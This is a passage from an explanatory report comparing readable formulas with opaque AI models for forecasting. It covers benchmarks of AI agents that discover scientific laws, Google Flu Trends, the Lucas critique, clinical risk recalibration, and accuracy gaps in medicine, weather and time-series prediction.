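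In one test, Murphy's agent had to find the law behind a simulated enzyme reaction with seven inputs, such as temperature and acidity. After 15 experiments on one reaction, it had found the true law but attached three unnecessary factors, and its error was 0.033. A rival system that combined a language model with PySR had an error of 0.750, and its formula raised temperature to the power 25.8. On another reaction, the rival had the lower error, 0.018 compared with 0.115 for Murphy's agent.

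Murphy also had the agent model 30 virtual diabetes patients and predict how their blood sugar would respond to new combinations of meals and insulin. Its explicit models predicted this better than the same language model did when it received the same data and answered directly. This is encouraging for answering "what if" questions, but the two methods didn't use comparable amounts of computing, because the explicit models also used numerical fitting and simulation.

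### Finding altered laws of physics

Researchers often test agents in simulated worlds with altered laws, so that the agents can't succeed by remembering a textbook. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) contains 108 altered versions of 12 physical laws. For instance, gravity might weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. The agent chooses the inputs of each experiment, sees the result and, after its experiments, submits a formula. Each altered law appears once by itself and twice inside a larger system that partly hides its effects, for a total of 324 tasks. The score is the share of tasks in which the formula has the right form, even if its constants are wrong.

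In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran newer but mostly small models on the same benchmark. They also tested EpiCompass, a method in which the agent keeps a written tree of its hypotheses, marks which experiments support or contradict each one, and reviews the whole tree before submitting an answer.

| Model | Method | All tasks | Hardest tasks |
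|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Basic agent | 75.9% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Basic agent | 65.4% | 16.7% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | Basic agent | 66.5% | 12.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | EpiCompass | 72.1% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Basic agent | 37.7% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | EpiCompass | 53.0% | 17.6% |

Yu and colleagues also classified the mistakes in 243 attempts by another small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In 25% of the attempts, the agent made claims its own data didn't support. In 17% it considered too few kinds of explanation, and in 16% it kept a hypothesis after recognizing evidence against it. EpiCompass reduced these figures to 20%, 15% and 10%.

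Other weaknesses matter more for forecasting. When Zheng and colleagues added a tiny amount of random noise to the measurements, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 12–16%, and hospital data are far noisier than that. Access to a code interpreter helped weak models but hurt some strong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 50.6% to 40.9%, possibly because it began refining its first decent formula instead of looking for others.

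Choosing experiments cleverly may also matter less than the school example suggests. In *Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026), the older model GPT-4.1 tried 24 times with each method to find a law of medium difficulty. It succeeded 10 times with each of two methods that picked experiments for which its hypotheses predicted different results, and 11 times when a program picked experiments at random. Murphy has some evidence that well-chosen experiments beat random ones in chemistry, so the benefit may depend on the problem.

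### When knowing the old law gets in the way

In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the original and an altered version of each law. Some laws are classics, and others come from papers published between April and September 2026, after the models' training data ended. The table shows how often nine language models, on average, found the exact formula from four observations.

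| Source of the law | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Classic science | 58.6% | 0% |
| 2026 papers | 21.3% | 8.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that knowing familiar laws hinders models when those laws no longer hold. Having only four observations to work out an unfamiliar formula must explain part of the drop in performance. But the models also had only four observations for altered laws from 2026 papers and did better on those, which supports the conclusion unless the altered familiar laws were simply harder.

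OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 16.7% of the altered 2026 laws when it could choose its own experiments, up from 9.7% when it could not, but only 1.7% of the altered classics. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 8.3% to 1.4% on the altered 2026 laws when it chose its own experiments.

A forecaster faces the same danger after a policy change. For example, a language model trained on thousands of papers about ordinary flu seasons may keep fitting an ordinary season to data from a winter when schools were closed.

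### Laws from real data

Simulated worlds always contain a law to find. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) adds real measurements. It tests 14 models on two versions of each of 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. In the real version, a model receives data and tries to beat the best published formula on data it hasn't seen. Matching that formula scores 50, and perfect prediction scores 100. In the altered version, the researchers add new terms to a published formula, and the model has to recover the altered formula through simulated experiments with realistic noise.

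| Model | Fit to real data | Scientific checks passed | Recovery of altered laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9% | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8% | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8% | 58.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.7 | 77.0% | 44.7 |

The best models were about as accurate as the best published formulas. In the last column, recovering only the published part of an altered law earns 50 points. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of problems.

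A good fit was a poor guide to whether a formula made scientific sense. When Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same problem, the better-fitting one was also more scientifically valid only 53.6% of the time, barely above chance. In nuclear physics, one model's best-fitting formula contained a peak that doesn't exist. GPT-5.5 beat the published formula for the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but recovered only the trend in the altered version.

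Models also tried better formulas than the ones they submitted. GPT-5.4-mini often passed over a formula that would have scored about 14 points higher. For GPT-6 and Opus 5.5, the gap was only three or four points.

This study also contains the most direct test of reuse, because 52 of its problems involve several groups, such as different materials. The model finds one formula using some of the groups. The researchers then refit a few constants using part of the data from groups the model has never seen, and test the formula on the rest. In one problem, the model studies 11 crystals to find a formula for how crystals bend light, which is then tested on three new ones. GPT-6 scored 49.6 on these problems, so its formulas carried over to new groups about as well as the published ones. However, applying a formula to a new crystal is easier than applying one to a new decade, because the same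 physics holds for every crystal.

### Discoveries that other people can forecast with

A model that answers science questions well may still do poorly at research. Song, Lu and colleagues tested models on 1,125 questions from 43 research situations and on eight whole projects in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (December 2025). GPT-5 scored between 0.60 and 0.75 in chemistry, materials and physics, compared with 0.86 on a popular test of general science. Leading models from different companies often gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so agreement among them is weak evidence that a proposed mechanism is right.

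In the projects, models that did well on questions about chemical reactions surprisingly couldn't plan valid multi-step syntheses, while some that were poor at predicting the properties of metal compounds still found the best of 1.37 million candidates within 100 suggestions. Language models also beat PySR at finding the equations of simulated systems that change over time.

The metal compound is a discovery, but nobody can use it to forecast anything. The same is true of the link Saveliev and colleagues found between DNA marks and a gene-reading enzyme. Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, proposed an existing eye drug, ripasudil, as a treatment for a common cause of blindness, and experiments on cells supported the idea. This gives doctors a treatment to test but no equation for predicting who will recover.

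Predictive equations that other people have used are much harder to find. In 2025 Grundner and several colleagues built their formula for cloud cover into a global climate model. This is real use, but by largely the same team that developed the formula. The CDC includes forecasts from Google's AI-written programs in its flu ensemble, so an outside agency relies on the programs' forecasts, though not on any new mechanism. Discoveries often take years to spread, so it may be too early to expect more.

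### Google Flu Trends

A formula that works when people adopt it can still fail later. In 2008 Google began estimating current flu activity from searches, a week or two before CDC could publish its own figures. Its engineers compared 50 million common search terms with CDC's records of doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept 45 of them. The formula was short:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = a + b × ln(q / (1 − q))

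Here v is the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, q is the share of searches that use the chosen terms, and a and b are fitted constants. If b is close to 1 and both shares are small, a 50% rise in flu searches raises the estimate by about 50%, whatever caused the rise.

Google Flu Trends' estimates were far too low in the spring of 2009, when swine flu arrived outside the usual season. Google changed the search terms the model used, but from August 2011 the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and at the peak of the 2012–13 season they were about double the CDC's figure. In 2014 David Lazer and three colleagues pointed to changes in Google's search engine as a likely cause. The search engine had started suggesting related health searches, so people made more flu searches without being any sicker. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

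Lazer and his colleagues also found that the CDC's figures from a few weeks earlier predicted current flu activity better than Google's formula did, and that combining the two worked better still. Google could have removed much of the error by regularly correcting the formula against the CDC's latest figures. Outsiders couldn't easily rebuild the formula because Google never published the full list of search terms.

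### The Lucas critique

Google's formula failed partly because Google changed the search engine. A fitted relationship can also fail because people respond to the policy it was meant to guide. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, known as the *Lucas critique*, in 1976.

The classic example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

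with everything in percent. For years people expect inflation of 2%, and whenever it reaches 4%, unemployment falls to 5%. An economist who fits a line to these data might advise the government to keep inflation at 4% permanently. But once people expect 4%, they build it into wages and prices, and unemployment returns to 6%. The line described the past accurately and still gave bad advice.

The same could happen with the school formula. Its figure of 0.9 for closed schools comes from summer holidays, when many families are away. If schools close in January while parents still have to work, children may gather elsewhere and spread the flu there. Publishing a forecast can also change behavior, for example if an alarming one persuades people to stay home.

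Lucas wanted economists to model how people make decisions, so that a model could predict their response to a new policy. But habits and preferences can change too, so these models can have the same problem. Lucas's critique matters less for small changes, or for policies governments have already tried in similar conditions.

Unlike experiments, past records can also reflect decisions made for reasons that were not recorded. If officials closed schools only when they privately expected a bad outbreak, closures will appear alongside high admissions and may look harmful. Murphy assumes that no such hidden reasons affect the choice of action, and warns that without this assumption a model can predict well under the old policy and fail under a new one. Most public records probably violate this assumption to some extent.

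### Recalibrating clinical risk scores

Medicine has a routine way to reuse a model whose forecasts are too high or too low in a new place. The Framingham risk score, named after the Massachusetts town whose residents supplied the data, predicts heart disease from factors such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. Its usual form is

risk = 1 − S^exp(L − M)

L is the weighted sum of a person's risk factors, M is the population's average L, and S is the share of people with average risk factors who avoid heart disease for ten years. If S is 0.90, a person whose L is 0.7 above average has a risk of 19%. In a population where S is 0.97 and M is the same, that person's risk is 6%.

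To *recalibrate* the score, researchers replace S and M with local values and keep the weights. In a 2004 study of Chinese adults, the original formula predicted a rate of 20% among the tenth of men with the highest predicted risk, but the actual rate was 3%. Recalibration brought the predictions much closer to the outcomes.

The method needs much less data than building a new score, because it requires only two new numbers, S and M. But it doesn't change how people within the population rank by risk. If smoking does relatively more harm in one country than in another, researchers have to re-estimate the weights too.

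Scores also become outdated when treatment based on them works. Once doctors give statins to patients with high scores, those patients have fewer heart attacks. A researcher who refits the score without accounting for the treatment may conclude that high cholesterol is less dangerous than it is.

### What has to stay constant

These cases suggest what people should check before they apply an old model to a new place or time.

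| What has to stay constant | How it can change | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of each input | A search engine starts suggesting flu searches | Correct the model against a second source |
| The overall level of the outcome | Heart disease is rarer in another country | Recalibrate |
| The strength of each effect | A new flu strain spreads more easily | Re-estimate the constants |
| The form of the relationship | Families respond to closures in a new way | Look for a new model |
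| Whatever the model leaves out | Many more people get vaccinated | Add the missing input |

A model can be reused even when its constants change, as β and γ do in the epidemic equation, as long as someone can estimate the new values in time. A formula distilled from a network that has not learned a law, like the transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits, has no such constants to adjust.

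New inputs should also stay within the range of the old data. Mandve and Fernando point out that a formula can fit that range closely while leaving out a weak effect that becomes important outside it. For flu admissions, such an effect could be staff shortages, which might become important in a severe winter.

### Maintaining a model or generating a fresh one

If an AI can write a new model in an hour, a health department might prefer to replace its model regularly, as ERA did for each forecasting period. A new model can use the latest data and account for whatever has changed, but it has no track record, and reviewers have to read all of it.

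*EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves procedures that worked, such as where to find a country's flu data and how to clean them, and reuses them for later requests. But for each new forecast, it tries more than 30 forecasting methods on the most recent weeks and uses whichever did best. The table compares this approach with using one of two pretrained neural networks every time. The scores are errors relative to those of a naive forecast, so lower is better.

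| Method | Chinese data | US data |
|---|---|---|
| EpiGuard, choosing afresh each time | 1.38 | 0.90 |
| Toto 2.0 every time | 1.34 | 0.94 |
| Moirai 2.0 every time | 1.62 | 0.92 |

As Wei and colleagues argue, no single method was best on both datasets, but Toto 2.0 alone did almost as well overall as choosing a method afresh. This comparison slightly favors Toto, because nobody could have known in advance that it would be the one to keep. Still, EpiGuard compares methods on four weeks of data, which may be too few to tell a better method from a lucky one. All three rows rely on opaque models, so they provide evidence about replacing models but don't show whether a readable model would do as well.

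The saved procedures resemble the notes that Gooen would still store, and they avoid some of the work of starting again. Whether to keep the model itself probably depends on what has changed. If flu is simply more severe this winter, re-estimating a constant or two is quick, and people can still compare this year's forecasts with last year's. If a new disease appears, or hospitals start counting admissions differently, the old formula may be of little use.

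The department could also keep its current formula and have an AI write an alternative each September. It would run both through the winter and switch only if the alternative did clearly better. One winter may not be long enough to decide, in which case the department would do better to keep the current formula, because its staff already know its weaknesses.

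## How much accuracy explicit models give up

Forecasters who use a formula people can read instead of an opaque model may give up some accuracy. How much they lose depends heavily on the subject. Researchers have found almost no loss in predicting where aftershocks will strike or how teenagers' lives will turn out. Opaque models are clearly more accurate for temperatures a few days ahead and for series such as retail sales and electricity demand.

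A fair comparison uses the same data and scoring rule for both kinds of model, and the best available model of each kind. Many studies put great effort into the opaque model and very little into the simple one.

### Where aftershocks strike

In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and three colleagues trained a neural network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. They divided the surrounding area into cells and gave the network 12 numbers for each cell describing how the earthquake had changed the stress in the rock. The network had 13,451 parameters.

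AUC (area under the curve), like the C-index, is the share of pairs that a model ranks in the right order. Here each pair is one cell with an aftershock and one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The network had an AUC of 0.85, while Coulomb stress, the classical physical measure, had only 0.58.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network for aftershock*, reproduced the network's score and then matched it with a logistic regression that had one stress measure as its input and two adjustable numbers. They also tried two quantities that seismologists can measure more directly, the distance r from the cell to the fault rupture and the average slip d along the fault, both in meters:

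P(aftershock) = 1 / (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d))

This formula has three adjustable numbers and an AUC of 0.86. After an earthquake with 1 meter of slip, it gives a probability of 71% for a cell 10 km from the rupture and 38% for one 40 km away. Each doubling of the distance roughly halves the odds.

Those percentages are useful for ranking cells but not as probabilities. Only 5.4% of the cells that the formula rated above 50% had an aftershock, and the network did no better. The developers trained the network on equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks, although most real cells have none. AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it depends only on the ranking.

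The comparison is seven years old, so it leaves open whether a newer network would do better. But it shows that the network's apparent lead of 0.27 came from comparing it with a poor alternative. Some of the network's developers had already reported in 2017 that single stress measures reached an AUC of about 0.85.

### How teenagers' lives turn out

In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, hundreds of researchers competed to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their families. They had survey data on the same families from the child's birth to age nine. The best entries were only modestly more accurate than a linear regression with four inputs that an expert chose.

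Six outcomes are not many, so Salganik and three others have since repeated the exercise with 484 outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, from simple regressions to neural networks, and chose the best using separate data. They compared the best model with a regression on a single, automatically selected input.

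The winner's median R² was 0.03, barely better than always guessing the average, and its median lead over the one-input regression was 0.01. The regression did better on 31% of outcomes. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the winner's median lead was 0.06.

An explicit model gives up very little accuracy here, partly because the alternatives have so little to begin with. The result also comes from only 2,121 families, and each model used at most 50 inputs. Cantrell and colleagues didn't test the newest kinds of neural network for tabular data, which might do better.

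### Why noisy outcomes favor simple models

Rudin's Rashomon set offers an explanation for these results. Formally, it contains every model whose error is within some small margin ε of the best:

Rashomon set = all models f with error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε

As Rudin argues, a large set of models with similar accuracy probably includes a simple one. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova and colleagues, 2023) argues that noise, or variation in the outcomes that the inputs can't predict, tends to make this set large.

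One reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a complicated model misclassifies 2% of cases and a simple one 10%. Now let chance reverse the outcome in a fraction ρ of all cases. A model that used to be wrong in a fraction e of them will be wrong in

e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

With ρ at 0.3, the error rates become 30.8% and 34.0%, so the gap shrinks from 8 points to 3.2. With ρ at 0.45, the gap is 0.8 points. If ε is one point, that much noise brings the simple model into the Rashomon set.

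Semenova and colleagues describe a second route, which depends on how analysts choose models. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next, and a flexible model can fit this variation as if it were a pattern. When analysts see the flexible model do badly on new data, they switch to a simpler type, in which a larger share of the possible models are nearly as good as the best of that type.

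A geometric argument suggests that even simpler models will be accurate enough. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) treats the Rashomon set as a region in the space of all possible functions. Suppose this region contains every curve within two percentage points of some complicated risk curve. A smooth curve through the middle of its wiggles will probably stay within two points as well, and if it does, it is in the set too.

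This argument requires that the simpler type of model be able to come close to the complicated one, which a short formula can't do if the inputs are the pixels of a photograph. It also requires enough noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the opposite case, in which a complicated function determines every outcome with no randomness. Reading handwritten digits is close to that case, since people can nearly always tell which digit the writer meant. Breiman's best system for reading them needed more than 1,000 trees.

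How noisy an outcome is also depends on what the forecaster knows. A formula that uses only a company's revenue may do no better than chance at predicting when the company will go public, while an AI that has read the chief executive's latest interview may predict the date fairly well. A large Rashomon set for the revenue data would not show how the formula's accuracy compares with that AI's.

Finally, two models can be equally accurate on average and still give different predictions for the same person. A patient's risk might be 20% under one model and 40% under the other, so that patient's treatment could depend on which model the department had chosen.

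### Clinical risk prediction

Medical researchers have probably compared readable and opaque models more often than researchers in any other field. The readable model is usually logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a patient's characteristics into a probability. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) collected 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning from studies published in 2016 and 2017.

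They marked a comparison as at high risk of bias if, for example, the two methods had different inputs or the accuracy test was unsound. They measured the gap in logit(AUC), which is ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)).

| Comparisons | Machine learning's lead in logit(AUC) | Its AUC if logistic regression scores 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 145 at low risk of bias | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) |
| 137 at high risk of bias | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.86) |

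Machine learning scored higher only where the comparison was questionable. But the interval for the sounder comparisons is wide enough to include a difference of 0.03 in either direction, and single studies can be even less informative. In *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, logistic regression scored 0.881 and the best alternative 0.885. With 78 patients, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.031 or more.

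The review also predates *tabular foundation models*, large neural networks trained on millions of artificial tables. The best known is TabPFN. A hospital can give such a network a table of its past patients as a prompt, and the network estimates risks for new patients without further training.

*Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction on real-world* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on eight datasets from a hospital in Jining, China. The best method beat logistic regression by 0.001 on one dataset (0.786 against 0.785), 0.014 on another (0.901 against 0.887) and 0.056 on a third (0.887 against 0.831).

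The largest of these gaps would matter to patients. With each model at its best threshold, TabPFN identified 88.0% of the patients who had the outcome and logistic regression identified 83.7%, with similar rates of false alarms. Logistic regression would therefore miss about 43 more of every 1,000 patients with the outcome, a larger loss than in the earlier illustration of London's argument. On the dataset with almost no gap, logistic regression identified slightly more of the patients with the outcome than TabPFN did.

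Other recent studies also found logistic regression less accurate than other methods. It was not the most accurate method on any of the 12 tasks in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026). The best collection of decision trees beat TabPFN on ten tasks and lost on the other two, usually by no more than 0.02 in AUC. Outside medicine, a newer version of TabPFN had a higher AUC than logistic regression on all 14 loan-default datasets in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026).

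A patient deciding on an operation also needs the predicted risk to be right. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) tested this with simulated patients whose true risks were known. TabPFN-3.5 and a version of logistic regression designed for small samples had equivalent calibration in 44 of 48 scenarios. TabPFN-3.5 was better calibrated in the other four, all of which had 200 patients and only about six events.

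Ebrahim counted models as equivalent despite fairly large differences, up to one percentage point in most scenarios. In 12 of the 48 scenarios, even a perfect model counted as at best equivalent to logistic regression. In a further 1,000 random scenarios, foundation models were better by more than a point in 25–38% and never worse by that much. Most of the better results came with few patients and many inputs.

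A readable model can be more accurate than plain logistic regression. An analyst can add a curve for age or a term for two drugs that interact, and the model still fits on a page. Only seven of the 71 studies in Christodoulou and colleagues' review reported looking for curved relationships in their regressions. Wu and colleagues' largest gap may therefore overstate how much accuracy a hospital has to give up to use a readable model.

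### Weather a few days ahead

Weather forecasting used to be the best example of a field where an explicit model was also the most accurate. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere and runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions to get a range of outcomes. Neural networks trained on past weather can now produce such ranges in minutes on a single graphics processor, and their ranges are usually more accurate.

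*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared them on land temperatures throughout 2022. Its main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which the weighted interval score approximates. Lower scores are again better. The table gives improvements over ECMWF's raw forecasts three days ahead.

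| Forecast | CRPS, all temperatures | Brier score, record heat |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 (neural network) | 25% | 24% |
| WeatherGen (neural network) | 17% | 21% |
| ECMWF with a statistical correction | 14% | 14% |

The correction in the last row is itself a short explicit model. It replaces the raw range with a bell curve:

temperature ~ Normal(a + b × average of the runs, c + d × variance of the runs)

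Analysts fit a, b, c and d to past forecasts and outcomes. Weather services routinely adjust their forecasts similarly, so the corrected forecast is the fairer comparison. WeatherNext 2's CRPS was about 13% lower than the corrected forecast's (0.75 / 0.86 ≈ 0.87), roughly half its lead over the raw forecast.

A physical model might be expected to forecast record heat better than an AI model. As *Beyond the record* (2026) points out, the equations of motion don't change when weather passes a historical record, whereas a neural network learns from a few decades of past weather. Earlier in 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that AI models underestimated records more than ECMWF's physical model did.

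Wessel and colleagues think the study compared different kinds of forecast. Suppose a city has an equal chance of reaching 34°C or 40°C tomorrow, and its record is 38°C. A network trained to minimize squared error will forecast the average, 37°C, so it will never predict a record. A single run of a physical model will predict one about half the time, even if it contains no better information. Comparing probability forecasts from both removes the problem.

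On that basis, the networks did better. Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures in 2022 were hotter than all of ECMWF's raw runs, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. The corrected forecasts missed about as few records as WeatherNext 2 but predicted too many. For every 100 records they predicted, only 72 occurred, compared with about 97 for WeatherNext 2.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by another method. It converted single-number forecasts from neural networks and physics-based models into probabilities, and found that two of the three neural networks were the most informative in most settings.

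The physical model is still needed because most of the networks, including those in Wessel and colleagues' study, start from an estimate of the current atmosphere that a physical model helps produce.

ECMWF's forecasts are also a poor guide to how much accuracy a readable model gives up. ECMWF's model is explicit, because its developers wrote down every step and can examine any part of it, such as how clouds form. But the program is far too large for one person to read, and it needs a supercomputer to run. The 13% is the loss from using a huge explicit model, and a weather formula short enough for outsiders to check would presumably lose much more.

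### Sales, energy and other time series

Developers have also built foundation models for time series. These networks learn from a huge number of past series and can forecast a new one without further training. Explicit alternatives include *exponential smoothing*, which gives more weight to recent values, and *ARIMA*, which predicts the next value from recent values and recent forecast errors.

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasting methods on 100 tasks, including energy, retail and health data. For forecasts given as ranges, Amazon's Chronos-2 had errors 47.3% lower than a seasonal naive forecast, while a combination of classical methods had errors 20.7% lower. Chronos-2's errors were about a third smaller than those of the classical combination (0.527 / 0.793 ≈ 0.66). For single-number forecasts, they were about 23% smaller.

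Extra information, such as planned promotions, helped Chronos-2 but doesn't explain most of its lead. TiRex, a network that ignored such information, still had errors about 28% smaller than the classical combination's.

A network may have seen the test data during training, although Chronos-2's developers reported no overlap with these tasks. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a study of 401 datasets used to test such models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data.

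To avoid this, they generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes and compared Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, with classical methods. Neither won overall. TimesFM-3's average error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in every scenario, while each classical method's was at least 2.2 times the best in some scenario. The classical methods did worst when they had only two years of seasonal data. With four or more years of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, automatic ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3.

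A hospital with two winters of admissions data might therefore be safer with TimesFM-3, while one with ten could do as well or better with a formula. On 101 real economic series from after TimesFM-3's documented training data, there was no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two approaches. This test is much smaller than *fev-bench*, but it suggests that the one-third gap on *fev-bench* won't apply everywhere.

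Opaque models also have less of an advantage when most of the values are zero, as with daily sales of a rarely bought product. *When, Not How Much* (2026) tested foundation models on a large retail dataset and found that most were slightly worse at ranking periods by how likely they were to have sales than a reference method that needed no training.

The gap may have widened for ERA's readable general program, whose errors on GIFT-Eval averaged 0.734 times those of a seasonal naive forecast. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports that TimesFM-3 scored between 0.51 and 0.70 on eight groups of short-range GIFT-Eval tasks and between about 0.62 and 0.80 on the medium-range ones. The exact difference can't be calculated from these scores because the two sets don't cover the same tasks.

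### Weak baselines and prepared inputs

As the example of the aftershock network showed, comparing an opaque model with a weak simple one can make the opaque model look much better than it is. Cantrell and colleagues checked for this in one of their few apparent successes, predicting teenagers' height. The best model had an R² of 0.62, while a regression that used only the child's sex had 0.33. Adding the child's height percentile at age nine raised the regression's R² to 0.62 as well.

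The same thing happens on a larger scale in time-series benchmarks, which often measure accuracy against a naive forecast. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) scored every model twice, against a forecast that repeats the last value and against a linear regression that also uses other relevant data. Every model's lead was much smaller against the regression, but the models ranked in the same order. A weak baseline may therefore be good enough for ranking opaque models, but it can't show how much accuracy a readable model would give up.

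Prepared inputs have the opposite effect and can make simple models look better than they are. An intensive care unit, for instance, records a patient's blood pressure many times a day. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) gave its simple models the last, average, lowest and highest value of each measurement, its standard deviation and the number of readings. Someone had already decided which features of the record might matter. A neural network can look for such features itself, so it gains less from being given them.

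Many of the smallest accuracy gaps between explicit and complex models come from data that experts had prepared. Specialists designed the questions in the survey behind the Fragile Families Challenge, and Cantrell and colleagues suspect that complex models would gain more from government records, which aren't designed for research. Christodoulou and colleagues left out studies of medical images and signals. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* describes machine learning as clearly superior for images and text, but its gains on tabular clinical data as inconsistent.

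A simple model can do well without prepared inputs. DeVries's network received stress figures that scientists had calculated using many assumptions, and Mignan and Broccardo's formula did slightly better using distance and slip. But Mignan and Broccardo had to know that distance and slip were worth trying. Where people don't know what to measure, a readable model is likely to lose more accuracy.

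### The gaps side by side

The table uses the strongest explicit model available in each comparison. It omits hospital admissions because the CDC's and Google's ensembles both mix readable and opaque models. It also omits one-off political questions, on which the LEAP study and Murphy's test give conflicting results. The measures differ between rows, so the gaps can't be compared directly.

| Field | Opaque model | Explicit model | Opaque model's lead | Uncertainty |
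|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aftershock locations, 2018–19 | Neural network | Distance and slip formula | −0.01 AUC | No interval given; 57 test earthquakes |
| Life outcomes at 15, 2026 | Best of up to 15,160 models, some of them simple | Regression on one input | 0.01 R² (median) | Regression ahead on 31% of outcomes |
| Clinical ranking, studies from 2016–17 | Various | Logistic regression | 0.00 AUC | About ±0.03 |
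| Clinical ranking, one hospital, 2026 | TabPFN or decision trees | Logistic regression | 0.001, 0.014 and 0.056 AUC on three datasets | About ±0.01 to ±0.015 for the opaque models' scores, where given |
| Clinical calibration, simulated, 2026 | TabPFN-3.5 | Penalized logistic regression | None in 44 of 48 scenarios | Margin of up to one percentage point |
| Temperature three days ahead, 2022 data | WeatherNext 2 | Corrected ECMWF forecast | About 13% lower CRPS | Roughly 12–14% |
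| Record heat three days ahead, 2022 data | WeatherNext 2 | Corrected ECMWF forecast | About 12% lower Brier score | Statistically significant; one year of data |
| 100 time-series tasks, 2025 | Chronos-2 | Combination of classical methods | About 34% lower error for ranges | Statistically significant |
| 101 recent economic series, 2026 | TimesFM-3 | Classical methods | No clear lead | Too few series to rule out a small one |

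## Whether people can find errors in an explicit model

The main reason to use an explicit model that is less accurate than an opaque one is that people can find and correct its mistakes. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. In one readable model, doctors and researchers caught an error that could have killed patients. But in a large set of experiments, people who could see how a model worked were often worse at noticing its biggest mistakes.

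### Four things to check

Suppose an outside reviewer receives the growth formula, which predicts 1,142 weekly flu admissions four weeks from now. The formula could be wrong in at least four ways, and the reviewer would need a different kind of check for each.

| Question for the reviewer | Example of an error | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code do what its author claims? | It applies three weeks of growth instead of four and predicts 1,038 | The code and data |
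| Were the data available at the time? | Tests on past winters used figures that hospitals corrected later | Past forecasts and dated copies of the data |
| Are the assumptions sound? | Growth never slows down | A model that people can read |
| Does the model fit this case? | A large hospital began reporting this week, so the 10% rise isn't real growth | Knowledge of the case and of how the model uses its inputs |

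A reviewer can answer the questions about code and data even if the model is opaque. Anyone with a neural network's code and weights can rerun it and look for bugs in how it prepares the data. Bracher and Funk compared forecasts with later data revisions and found that ERA's apparent lead came from corrected data, without reading any of the programs. Sometimes a published description is enough to find an error. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), several language models were given only the paper about a gesture-recognition system, and they independently identified that test data had leaked into its training.

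Dated copies of the data don't rule out temporal leakage, because a language model may have learned the later outcomes in training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) examines this problem for financial news. An AI writing a flu program could likewise have learned in training that a past winter was severe and choose a formula that fits it, and someone reading the code would see nothing wrong.

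Assumptions are harder to check in an opaque model than in a readable one, where a reviewer can look through all of them. With an opaque model, the reviewer can change one input at a time and see how the forecast changes, but has to guess which inputs might be causing errors.

### The pneumonia model

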